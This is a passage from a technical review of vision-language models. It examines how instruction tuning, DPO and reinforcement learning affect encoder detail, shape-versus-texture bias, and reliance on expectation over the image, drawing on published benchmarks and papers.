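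| Task and encoder | Read from the encoder | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points, CLIP | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching points, DINOv2 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Which object is closer, CLIP | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which object is closer, DINOv2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

DINOv2 is an encoder trained on images without captions. On matching points, both VLMs scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Fu and colleagues kept the encoders frozen when they built their VLMs, so training hadn't damaged the encoders. Direct readouts also usually beat the answers of three released VLMs whose encoders had been trained with the rest of the model.

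The direct readout has an advantage because the researchers chose the right calculation for it, while the VLM has to infer from the question that it should compare two patches. The result shows that the information is available, but doesn't show that it is easy to use. Fu and colleagues also found that the image vectors mostly kept this information as they passed through the language model. When they trained the encoder, connector or language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with equal numbers of trainable weights, training the language model generally helped most.

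#### Is the detail lost or just ignored?

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* that visual instruction tuning makes the language model discard detail. If a caption mentions only some people with a big flag, training on it does little to preserve the flag's colour or the number of people. They found that in LLaVA, the image vectors became much less similar to the encoder's output after the language model's first few layers.

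Their remedy adds a loss on the image vectors themselves. If $e_i$ is the vector for patch $i$ at a middle layer, $P$ a small trained network and $y_i$ the features that another vision model gives the same patch, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(P(e_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. With DINOv2 as the other vision model, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on What's Up, a test of spatial relations, rose from 40.1% to 48.6%, and its MMVP score from 28.2% to 33.3%. The encoder remained frozen. When the target was the model's own CLIP features, the scores were 44.5% and 29.3%. Preserving the encoder's detail therefore explains about half of the gain on What's Up and little of the gain on MMVP. DINOv2 supplied the rest.

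Yoon and colleagues also shuffled the image patches before they reached the language model. The ordinary model's correct answers to 788 spatial questions fell only from 400 to 374, so it hardly used the arrangement of the patches. The model trained with the new loss dropped from 414 correct answers to 360.

A layer can rearrange information without removing it, so the falling similarity doesn't prove that detail is lost. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that information useful for segmentation builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then drops steeply. By then, the text tokens may already contain the relevant information from the image. The evidence fits poor use of visual detail better than early loss of it, though both may occur.

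Two later papers also supervise the image vectors directly. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports gains with both frozen and unfrozen encoders, using 0.045% more training computation. It suggests that features from vision-only models may conflict with the language objective, although DINOv2, a vision-only model, was the best target overall in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) treats the problem as denoising the image vectors inside the language model.

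A capable language model can also make up for a weaker encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) took three VLMs built on CLIP and limited how much context their image features contained. The language model largely recovered the lost performance, so a VLM's benchmark score is an unreliable measure of its encoder.

### Gains without a measurable change in the encoder

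In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four simulated environments. In one, FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid while avoiding holes. They tested perception separately by asking the model how many holes an image showed, and trained probes to predict the count from the encoder and from two layers of the language model.

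Before training, the model answered only 28.9% of these questions correctly, although a probe on the middle layer of its language model could predict 80.6% of the counts. During training, the middle layer's probe accuracy rose to 91.7%, while the encoder's stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%. The model's own answers also improved in all four environments. SFT on expert play did not produce this improvement.

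This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' result. The FrozenLake probe had 180 test images, so the encoder's highest and lowest scores differ by only six images, and a two-point improvement would be fewer than four. The GRPO run also lasted only 150 steps, a tenth as long as Song and colleagues' run. Zhang and colleagues note that the encoder's features could change even if probe accuracy stays stable. Their result does show that a model can get better at answering visual questions without a matching improvement in its encoder.

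They attribute part of the gain to attention. After training, the attention that image tokens received relative to the average token rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358. To test whether attention matters, they added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later layers of the untrained model. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the hole-counting questions and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other environments. Adding the constant to text tokens instead lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) likewise found that reasoning tokens consistently attended more to image tokens after reinforcement learning.

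However, *Seeing but Not Believing* found that the deeper layers of VLMs often attend to the correct evidence even when the model gives a wrong answer.

### Better features and preferred cues

An encoder can improve on all these tests without changing which visual cues it relies on most. If a probe classifies more cat images correctly after DPO, the encoder may now separate fur patterns more clearly, or outlines, or both. Better segmentation is ambiguous in the same way, because texture alone is often enough to identify a patch of grass or brick.

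A probe also learns its own weighting of the features, and the language model may weight them differently. Even if the encoder represents both the outline and the fur accurately, the VLM's answer depends on which one the language model relies on.

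## Do the methods change the preference for texture or shape?

There is no good evidence that either method changes whether a VLM prefers texture or shape. In the one direct comparison, visual instruction tuning changed a model's shape bias by less than half a point. The closest comparison for preference training tested RLHF rather than DPO and also found almost no change. Both comparisons were small enough that they could have missed a shift of several points.

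### A cat with an elephant's skin

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both indicate a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by using style transfer, which keeps the contours of one image but applies the surface pattern of another. One of their pictures has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71% and the altered picture "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

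The full cue-conflict test has 1,280 such images. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle or truck. An answer can match the shape, match the texture or match neither, which gives two measures:

$$\text{cue accuracy} = \text{shape accuracy} + \text{texture accuracy}$$

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape accuracy}}{\text{cue accuracy}}$$

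Shape accuracy is the share of all images on which the model's answer matches the shape's category, and texture accuracy is the share on which it matches the texture's category. If a model's answers match the shape on 48 images out of 100, the texture on 32 and neither on 20, its cue accuracy is 80% and its shape bias is 60%.

People had a shape bias of 96%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a shape bias of 22%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports about 60% for CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in many VLMs. Training on captions can't fully explain why CLIP ViT-L/14 scored higher than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, because a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 scored only 21%.

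### Before and after visual instruction tuning

Gavrikov and colleagues tested VLMs in two ways. In one, the model chose from 16 lettered options. In the other, it wrote a short caption, and a text-matching model found the closest category. They left out 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, so 1,200 remained.

They also compared LLaVA-1.5-7B after connector training with the same model after visual instruction tuning. Before tuning, the model couldn't follow the multiple-choice instructions, so the comparison uses only captions.

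| Captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Cue accuracy | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Shape bias without generic captions | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Cue accuracy without generic captions | 90.3% | 87.2% |
| Captions that name exactly one category | 54.1% | 73.8% |
| Generic captions, which name no category | 31.4% | 19.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 143.5 | 12.1 |

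The text-matching model assigns even generic captions to a category, so the first two rows include guesses. Without those captions, shape bias fell by 1.7 points instead of 0.4. Gavrikov and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning increased texture bias in this model.

The drop is too small to support that. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}$, where $b$ is the shape bias and $n$ is the number of answers that match either cue. The tuned model matched a cue on about 913 of the 1,200 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 points, though this is only a rough guide. Both versions described the same images, which probably makes the comparison more precise, but the images reuse just 160 object pictures and 48 textures, which makes it less precise.

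The table shows a much clearer change in how many categories the captions named. After tuning, more captions named a single category, and the share that named two or more fell from 14.5% to 7.0%. Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that the model was forgetting one of the cues. But its captions were also about a twelfth as long, which left less room to mention both a cat and an elephant.

The result from LLaVA-1.5 may not apply to VLMs with an unfrozen encoder, because LLaVA-1.5's encoder was frozen. Training an encoder can greatly change its preference. Fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder to classify ImageNet photographs reduced its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%, but reduced its cue accuracy by only one percentage point.

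### VLMs compared with their own encoders

Gavrikov and colleagues also compared 11 VLMs with the encoders inside them. To test an encoder alone, they picked the category name whose CLIP vector was closest to the image's. Compared with their encoders, some VLMs relied more on shape and others more on texture.

| VLM | Shape bias relative to its encoder, in points |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B | +7.4 |
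| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +1.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −0.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | −3.9 |
| Emu2-Chat, a 37-billion-parameter model | −9.5 |

Only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant, two upwards and two downwards, and the average over all 11 is almost exactly zero. This doesn't fit well with the paper's broader conclusion that VLMs favour shape more than their encoders do. Most of the VLMs score above CLIP ViT-L/14's 60%, but some of them use other encoders that already had a higher shape bias.

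The language model does affect individual answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B and its encoder scored 77% on a measure of how often two observers fail to name the shape on the same images, where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is chance. Scores for the other VLMs ranged from 51% to 79%.

The VLMs whose probabilities could be read also gave their chosen option a very high probability. LLaVA-NeXT-7B usually gave one option nearly all the probability, and its two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. So even a model that chooses shape 60% of the time tends to use one cue and ignore the other on each image, rather than weighing them 60 to 40.

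### Preference training

In the 2024 comparison, only the two sizes of LLaVA-RLHF are known to have had preference training. The table shows their multiple-choice results next to LLaVA-1.5's. The shape and texture accuracies can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Shape accuracy | Texture accuracy | Cue accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 31.2% | 80.75% | 61.4% |
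| LLaVA-RLHF-7B | 42.0% | 26.1% | 68.08% | 61.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 51.4% | 28.8% | 80.25% | 64.1% |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B | 51.0% | 29.4% | 80.42% | 63.4% |

Neither difference in shape bias is larger than sampling error, which is again about four points either way. At 7B, the ratio of shape to texture answers held steady because both fell by about 15%, while the share of answers that matched neither cue rose from 19% to 32%. Some of those answers may have been badly formatted, because Gavrikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't tell which option it meant. The gap in cue accuracy, the share of answers that matched either cue, was smaller for captions, at 71.8% against 76.1%.

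The comparison also doesn't isolate RLHF, because LLaVA-RLHF started from the original LLaVA, not LLaVA-1.5, and Sun and colleagues used their own fine-tuning data. The 7B version takes images at 256 × 256 pixels, compared with 336 × 336 for LLaVA-1.5. The lower resolution could account for some of the lost accuracy. It could also have hidden a shift towards texture, if blurring the surface patterns pushed the model back towards shape. The 13B version uses the higher resolution, and both its scores barely differ from LLaVA-1.5's. A proper baseline would be the fine-tuned model to which Sun and colleagues applied RLHF, but it wasn't tested.

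GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases, at 47.9% on the multiple-choice questions. This is weak evidence about the effect of preference training, since no earlier version was available for comparison and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's RLHF included images. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude only that RLHF doesn't guarantee human-like visual preferences, and these results don't support a much stronger conclusion.

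No known study tests the same VLM's shape bias before and after DPO. LLaVA-RLHF is weak evidence about DPO because Sun and colleagues used PPO and trained only small LoRA additions to the model. DPO that also updates the encoder, as in Song and colleagues' experiments, might change the preference even if RLHF did not change LLaVA's.

The content of the preference pairs probably matters too. For a photograph of a real cat, a pair in which "cat" is preferred to "dog" rewards the use of any visual evidence that distinguishes the two animals. Pairs that reward naming the breed might strengthen the use of coat patterns, but pairs about which objects are present might have no consistent effect.

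### Problems with the score

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the ratio because it does not reflect absolute accuracy, a problem that the 7B results illustrate. A model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. If training makes a model worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes, its shape bias still rises.

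They also found that the textures in the images are often hard to make out. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people who tried to identify the cues scored 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. People's strong preference for shape may therefore come partly from failing to recognise the textures. This matters less when comparing one model before and after training, since the images stay the same.

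Their alternative presents shape and texture in separate images and records how highly the model ranks the right category among all its options. For $N$ images, where $r_i$ is the rank of the right category for image $i$,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}$$

so a right answer in first place counts 1 and one in fourth place counts 0.25. The choice of test can change the conclusion about a training method. In the original test, adversarial training, which makes classifiers robust to tiny changes in their input, significantly increased ResNet-50's preference for shape. In the new one, it had no significant effect.

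However, the two tests measure somewhat different things. A model might recognise textures and shapes equally well on their own and still rely on texture when the two conflict. *Position*, a 2026 paper on texture bias, used simple, tightly controlled images and found that standard classifiers still favour texture over overall shape in such conflicts.

The amount of texture around the object also affects the score. In the standard images, texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of unchanged models about as much as special training raised it on the original images.

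### Newer models and bare outlines

There also seem to be no published shape-bias scores from this test for VLMs released in 2025 or 2026. The closest results come from *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026), which tested whether 26 VLMs could name objects from white silhouettes on a black background. On images of 100 ImageNet categories, 16 open models averaged 41.4% with the original photographs and 6.2% with silhouettes. On thin objects with distinctive outlines, the averages were almost equal, at 47.5% and 46.5%. The size of the drop also varied a lot between proprietary models. When asked to name 1,160 Pokémon, GPT-4.1 fell from 79.0% to 49.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.1% to 53.1%.

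Baranwal and colleagues attribute the drop to texture bias, but a silhouette also lacks colour, background and every contour inside the object. They also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, which may have removed some detail. A model could fail to name a silhouette and still choose the cat over the elephant when the cat's eyes and whiskers are visible. The results show that many VLMs recognise outlines poorly, but not whether they prefer texture or shape when both are present, or how training affects that preference.

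### What prompts and image changes can do

Changing the question shifted shape bias much more than instruction tuning or RLHF appears to have done. Gavrikov and colleagues first told the models to identify the primary "shape" or "texture" in the image, then had a language model search for more effective wording. With InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias was 68% with the neutral question and ranged from about 49% to 72% across prompts. Cue accuracy stayed much the same, so the prompts changed the balance between the cues rather than simply making one kind of answer fail.

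The models were easier to push towards texture than towards shape. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a prompt about "surface characteristics and patterns" lowered shape bias from 59% to 51%. The prompt search used the same images as the final test, so the best prompts might work less well on new images. People also found it hard to set aside their preference for shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape, their shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70%.

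Altering the image had a far larger effect. Adding random noise, which obscures fine surface patterns, raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7%. Cutting the image into small squares and shuffling them, which breaks up the outline, lowered it to 6.1%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's range was similar, from 8.4% to 89.5%. Mild changes made answers based on the favoured cue more common, but stronger ones shifted the bias by destroying the other cue, and accuracy fell. These results show that both cues can guide a VLM's answer, but not that the model's preference changed, since a model can rely on shape simply because the texture is obscured.

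Noise and blur also occur in real photographs. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of image damage disrupt shape and others disrupt texture. It also reports that correcting for both while the model generates its answer makes the model more robust without further training.

### Coarse forms and fine detail

A related test uses spatial frequency instead of shape and texture. Each picture combines the low frequencies of one object with the high frequencies of another. Low frequencies are the gradual changes in brightness that remain in a blurred photograph, and high frequencies are the sharp edges and fine detail. This division only partly matches the one between shape and texture, because an object's outline contains both low and high frequencies.

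In the 2024 experiments, InternVL-Chat 1.1 chose the low-frequency object in 34.5% of the answers that matched either the low-frequency or the high-frequency object, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B did so in 52.4%. Changing the prompt shifted these scores by only about six points at most in each model, compared with 23 points for shape and texture in InternVL-Chat 1.1.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, repeated the frequency test on current models and tested six other conflicts, none of which was texture against shape. This time they searched for prompts on one set of object categories and tested them on another. The figures are the share of answers that followed the low frequencies.

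| Observer | Neutral question | Prompt for low frequencies | Prompt for high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.1% | 56.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 63.1% | 41.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60.4% | 67.5% | 52.1% |

Prompts shifted these models by 15 to 23 points, far short of full control. They worked almost perfectly for other conflicts. When two objects stood side by side, models asked to describe the left or right half described the correct object at least 99.8% of the time. Prompts may have less effect on the use of frequency cues partly because those cues are hard to extract. Linear probes could identify the left and right objects from the models' image vectors with at least 96% accuracy, but the two frequency cues with at most 72%.

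All these models had already been through instruction tuning, so the results don't show where their preferences came from. Image settings can also change a model's apparent preference, even when its weights stay the same. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, followed the low frequencies in 42.1% of answers with its usual limit of 1,120 image tokens, and in 80.5% with a limit of 70. With fewer tokens, each one covers a larger area, which averages away fine detail. An experimenter who compares two models with different image settings, as with LLaVA-RLHF-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, could mistake an effect of the settings for an effect of training.

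The mixing rule matters just as much. Each of the 2026 images combined the lowest 15% of the frequency range from one object with the rest from another. When Gavrikov and colleagues lowered that cutoff to 5%, the four models they tested followed the high frequencies at least 98.7% of the time. When they raised it to 30%, all four followed the low frequencies more than 92% of the time. A score near 50% therefore depends on the cutoff, and scores can be meaningfully compared only when they come from the same images.

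### Training on images where the cues disagree

Training can change a preference almost completely if the data reward one cue over the other. Gavrikov and colleagues froze Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B and trained only 32 extra vectors, which they added to the encoder's input alongside the image patches. The training images were cue conflicts, and the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t - \lambda \log \sum_{c \in S} p_c$$

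where $p_t$ is the probability of the object shown in the desired cue, $S$ is the set of objects in the picture and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is close to the ordinary supervised loss for a one-letter answer. The second stops the model from naming objects that aren't there.

On new object categories, vectors trained for low frequencies made both models follow the low frequencies about 99% of the time. Vectors trained for high frequencies reached 98.7% with InternVL3.5-8B and 87.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. The method failed for some other cues, including most of the colour channels.

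Geirhos and colleagues had similarly increased shape bias by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after training on the original photographs.

This suggests why visual instruction tuning and preference training might leave the preference for texture or shape mostly unchanged. The training photographs nearly always show objects whose shape and texture agree, so a model can lower the loss using either cue. This explanation is plausible but untested in VLMs. Adding cue-conflict images to the training data could test it. For the cat with an elephant's skin, visual instruction tuning would use "cat" as the reference answer, and DPO would use "cat" as the chosen answer and "elephant" as the rejected one.

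Such training could reduce accuracy on ordinary images, where texture is useful. The ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures classified 60.2% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Training on both kinds of picture raised this to 74.6%, and a final round on normal photographs to 76.7%.

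## Do the methods make models trust expectation over the image?

There is little evidence that visual instruction tuning or ordinary DPO makes a VLM more likely to answer from expectation when the image shows something else. Both methods make the model better at predicting answers without the image, but it can improve at this and still use the image as much as before. On images that contradict expectation, ordinary DPO changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by about three points at most. Training on the same kind of conflict as the test produced larger changes.

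### Missing the fifth leg or ignoring it

Researchers test whether models trust expectation over the image in three main ways. They alter part of a familiar object, show a scene that contradicts a common fact, or pair an image with text that contradicts it.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, used realistic AI-generated pictures of 91 animals, each with one leg too many. Suppose the picture shows a five-legged dog and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" The right answer is 5, the usual count is 4, and 3 or 6 would be an ordinary miscount. A model that answers 4 may be relying on what it knows about dogs, or may have failed to see the fifth leg. Several checks help to tell which:

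- **Ask about the unaltered picture.** Five leading models from early 2025 answered every such question correctly, so they knew the subjects and their usual counts. They may not have counted, since recall gives the same answer.
- **Look at the errors as a group.** Poor counting should produce a mix of wrong numbers, while expectation produces the usual one. With only one extra leg, overlooking it also gives 4, so pictures with two or three extra parts are more informative.
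- **Test the encoder separately.** Probes on VLMs' vision encoders got leg counts right 95% of the time, so the information about the extra leg was usually available.
- **Make the animal harder to recognise but keep its legs sharp.** If accuracy rises, recognising the animal was part of the problem.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran this last check on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points on average. Blurring can't reveal a leg that the models couldn't see before, although the sharp patch may have shown them where to look. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) adds a control that has no usual answer, so failure on it suggests trouble with the visual task itself.

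The term "language bias" can be misleading. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed. Recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to trigger the expectation, which the model could have learned from text or from pictures of ordinary parrots.

### How often expectation wins

These scores come from different finished models, so they measure the size of the problem but not the effect of training. Vo and colleagues tested five models on questions about altered images. Averaged over seven tasks, the models answered 17% of the questions correctly and gave the expected answer 76% of the time. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) later ran four of the tasks on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average accuracy.

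| Altered subject | Five models, 2025 | Fourteen models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 11.4% |

Some of these images are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% on the full benchmark under time limits. CounterCount is a cleaner test because people scored 98.9% on its ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. The 16 VLMs tested averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% and 47.5%, while the open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6% of the altered images right. These scores are much higher than those in the table, but the images differ, so the gap doesn't show how much models have improved.

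About 77% of the errors on CounterCount's altered images matched the usual count, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen evenly among the three wrong options. Models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of images with a part removed and 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

The kind of subject also affects how often a model gives the expected answer. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave it for 84.5% of counting questions about altered images, but for only 14.5% of questions about industrial ones.

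The image usually wins when the surprising thing is a whole object. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used scenes such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Eleven open models followed the image in 64% to 82% of these conflicts. To find out what tips the balance, they fitted

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{image wins}) = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c$$

where $\tau$ is the clarity of the image and $\pi$ is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image. Both weights, $a$ and $b$, were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models. But clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the difference between one conflict and another comes from something else.

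Models also make the opposite mistake of trusting the image when asked for general knowledge, so they have no fixed preference for expectation over sight. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), five models had to answer from general knowledge while looking at an altered picture. They often reported what the picture showed instead, and accuracy fell from 86–96% to 18–56%. In an example from *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT had to complete the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Without an image, it gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With an image that contradicted this, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became more likely, at 26%.

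### Does instruction tuning create language bias?

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, argue that it does. ("LVLM" is another name for a VLM.) They tracked two quantities while LLaVA-1.5-7B went through visual instruction tuning:

$$R = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)}, \qquad B = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before tuning and $y$ is the reference answer. $R$ measures how much more likely tuning has made that answer when the model has the image. $B$, which Chen and Li define as language bias, measures the same thing without the image. The curves for $R$ and $B$ were nearly identical, and Chen and Li conclude that the model's improvement came from text. They blame the training objective, which rewards any increase in the answer's probability, even if the increase doesn't depend on the image.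 Freezing the encoder of another model, LLaVA-NeXT-3B, barely changed how $B$ developed.

However, a high $B$ doesn't mean that the model relies less on the image. Subtracting one quantity from the other gives

$$R - B = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is how much the image helps the tuned model predict the answer, and the second is how much it helped before tuning. Suppose tuning raises the answer's log-probability from −60 to −40 with the image and from −70 to −50 without it. Both $R$ and $B$ are 20, but the image adds 10 both before and after tuning. Nearly identical curves therefore suggest that the image's contribution stayed about the same.

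A model that is learning how answers are worded should also show a large rise in $B$. In the earlier example of the man in the yellow shirt, only one of the nine tokens in the full-sentence answer required looking at the picture. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) offers some support for both interpretations. In that work, a first round of instruction tuning without images improved later scores on image benchmarks. The second round could then focus on vision, but the first also seemed to help the model use its stored knowledge as a shortcut.

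The evidence against DPO is somewhat stronger. On RLHF-V's preference pairs, the chosen answers gained more probability without the image than with it, so the image contributed less to predicting them. This fits the earlier finding that DPO can learn preferences from wording alone. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. However, these curves measure how predictable the training answers are and don't show what the model says when a picture contradicts its expectations.

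#### Was the model less biased before tuning?

Chen and Li say that LLaVA has minimal language bias before instruction tuning, but they didn't measure it. Their evidence is a single description of a person crossing a frozen lake. $B$ can't measure this bias at the start of tuning, because the model and the reference are then identical and $B$ is zero by definition.

This description runs to about 117 words in nine short sentences, so short answers don't explain the apparent lack of bias. In the texture experiments, too, LLaVA-1.5 wrote much longer captions before tuning than after. But the description may still be biased, because it mentions a digital camera, a wide-angle lens and the morning, which are plausible guesses for many photographs and hard to verify from one.

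A fair comparison would give both versions the same images that contradict expectation and match the length of their answers. Length matters because errors accumulate. After DPO, 2.8% of AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination at a length of 16 tokens, compared with 24.6% at 128 tokens.

#### Two penalties on text-only learning

Chen and Li propose a remedy for each method. Language bias regularisation (LBR) adds $\alpha|B|$ to the instruction-tuning loss, which keeps the model's text-only predictions close to where they started. Language bias penalty (LBP) adds $-\log\sigma(-\beta B)$ to a DPO loss with an anchor, which lowers the text-only probability of the training answers.

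Three annotators counted the errors in descriptions of 100 COCO images:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average length | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visual instruction tuning | 114.5 | 155 |
| Visual instruction tuning with LBR | 118.3 | 121 |
| DPO | 116.8 | 137 |
| DPO with LBP | 117.4 | 83 |

The descriptions were similar in length, so the models didn't improve by writing less. DPO alone led to fewer invented objects but more of nearly every other kind of error, such as wrong attributes and actions. LBP also helped on MMHal-Bench, where the hallucination rate was 66% after DPO alone, 54% with an anchor and 43% with both the anchor and LBP.

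LBR's other gains were mostly small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 50.1 to 54.0 on VizWiz and from 66.8 to 69.4 on ScienceQA, but most other scores changed by about a point or less. The share of Object HalBench replies with an invented object fell only from 54.7% to 52.2%. Further preference training lowered the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B's MMHal-Bench score from 3.28 to 2.98 with DPO and to 3.07 with LBP.

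Both penalties limit $B$ by design, so a lower $B$ isn't independent evidence that the model uses the image more. The error counts are better evidence, but they come from ordinary photographs. Chen and Li didn't test either remedy on images designed to contradict expectation.

### Image-DPO

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did test preference training on such images. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions, each with one image that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. A question might state that a football is a sphere, then ask for the shape of the ball in the picture, which is a ring. Given only the text, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92% of the time and never gave either of the answers that match the other two images. On the images that contradict expectation, it scored 66%, while people scored 98%.

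Image-DPO keeps the question and answer fixed and contrasts a good image $v$ with a damaged one $v'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\alpha\frac{p_\theta(y \mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,x)} - \alpha\frac{p_\theta(y \mid v',x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v',x)}\right)$$

This is close to mDPO's image term, except that it compares probability ratios without taking their logarithms. The VLM being trained helps make its own data by choosing tools to generate or edit images and writing questions and answers about the results. Luo and colleagues then damage the images by blurring them, pixelating them or editing their content.

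Image-DPO has been compared with other preference methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, Text-DPO, uses the same generated images and questions but contrasts two answers, as ordinary DPO does.

| Further training | Images that contradict expectation | Images that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 71.3% |
| SIMA, a self-improvement method | 27.8% | 68.7% |
| RLHF-V | 29.5% | 75.0% |
| V-DPO, which also contrasts images | 29.5% | 72.7% |
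| Text-DPO | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 74.3% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 75.0% |

Image-DPO's gain of 4.5 points on contradictory images is 27 more correct answers out of 600. The score also rose by 3.7 points on images that fit expectation, so part of the gain may come from the model answering better in general. Without the misleading statement before each question, the gain on contradictory images was only 1.7 points. The contrast between images still seems to help, because Text-DPO with damaged images scored only 31%.

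Results on other tests also improved slightly. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 14.2% of NaturalBench's question groups fully right, up from 12.7%. Its MM-Vet score rose from 31.1 to 32.3, and the share of its captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 49.1% to 45.0%. The 13B model improved by similar amounts.

Cambrian-8B made a much larger gain on ViLP, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but Image-DPO may mainly have taught it to follow the answer format. Before Image-DPO, it broke the instruction to answer in one word 62% of the time, and it scored about 48% when Luo and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong form.

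### Training on the conflict itself

Alam reported the largest before-and-after change, after training two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs in synthetic drawings of birds and four-legged animals. Before training, both models got every question about the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' benchmark wrong. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 34.6% for the 3B model and 21.8% for the 7B model, and reinforcement learning raised it to 23.1% and 22.2%. Accuracy barely improved on logos, flags and game boards, so the models had learned to count legs rather than to trust images over expectation in general.

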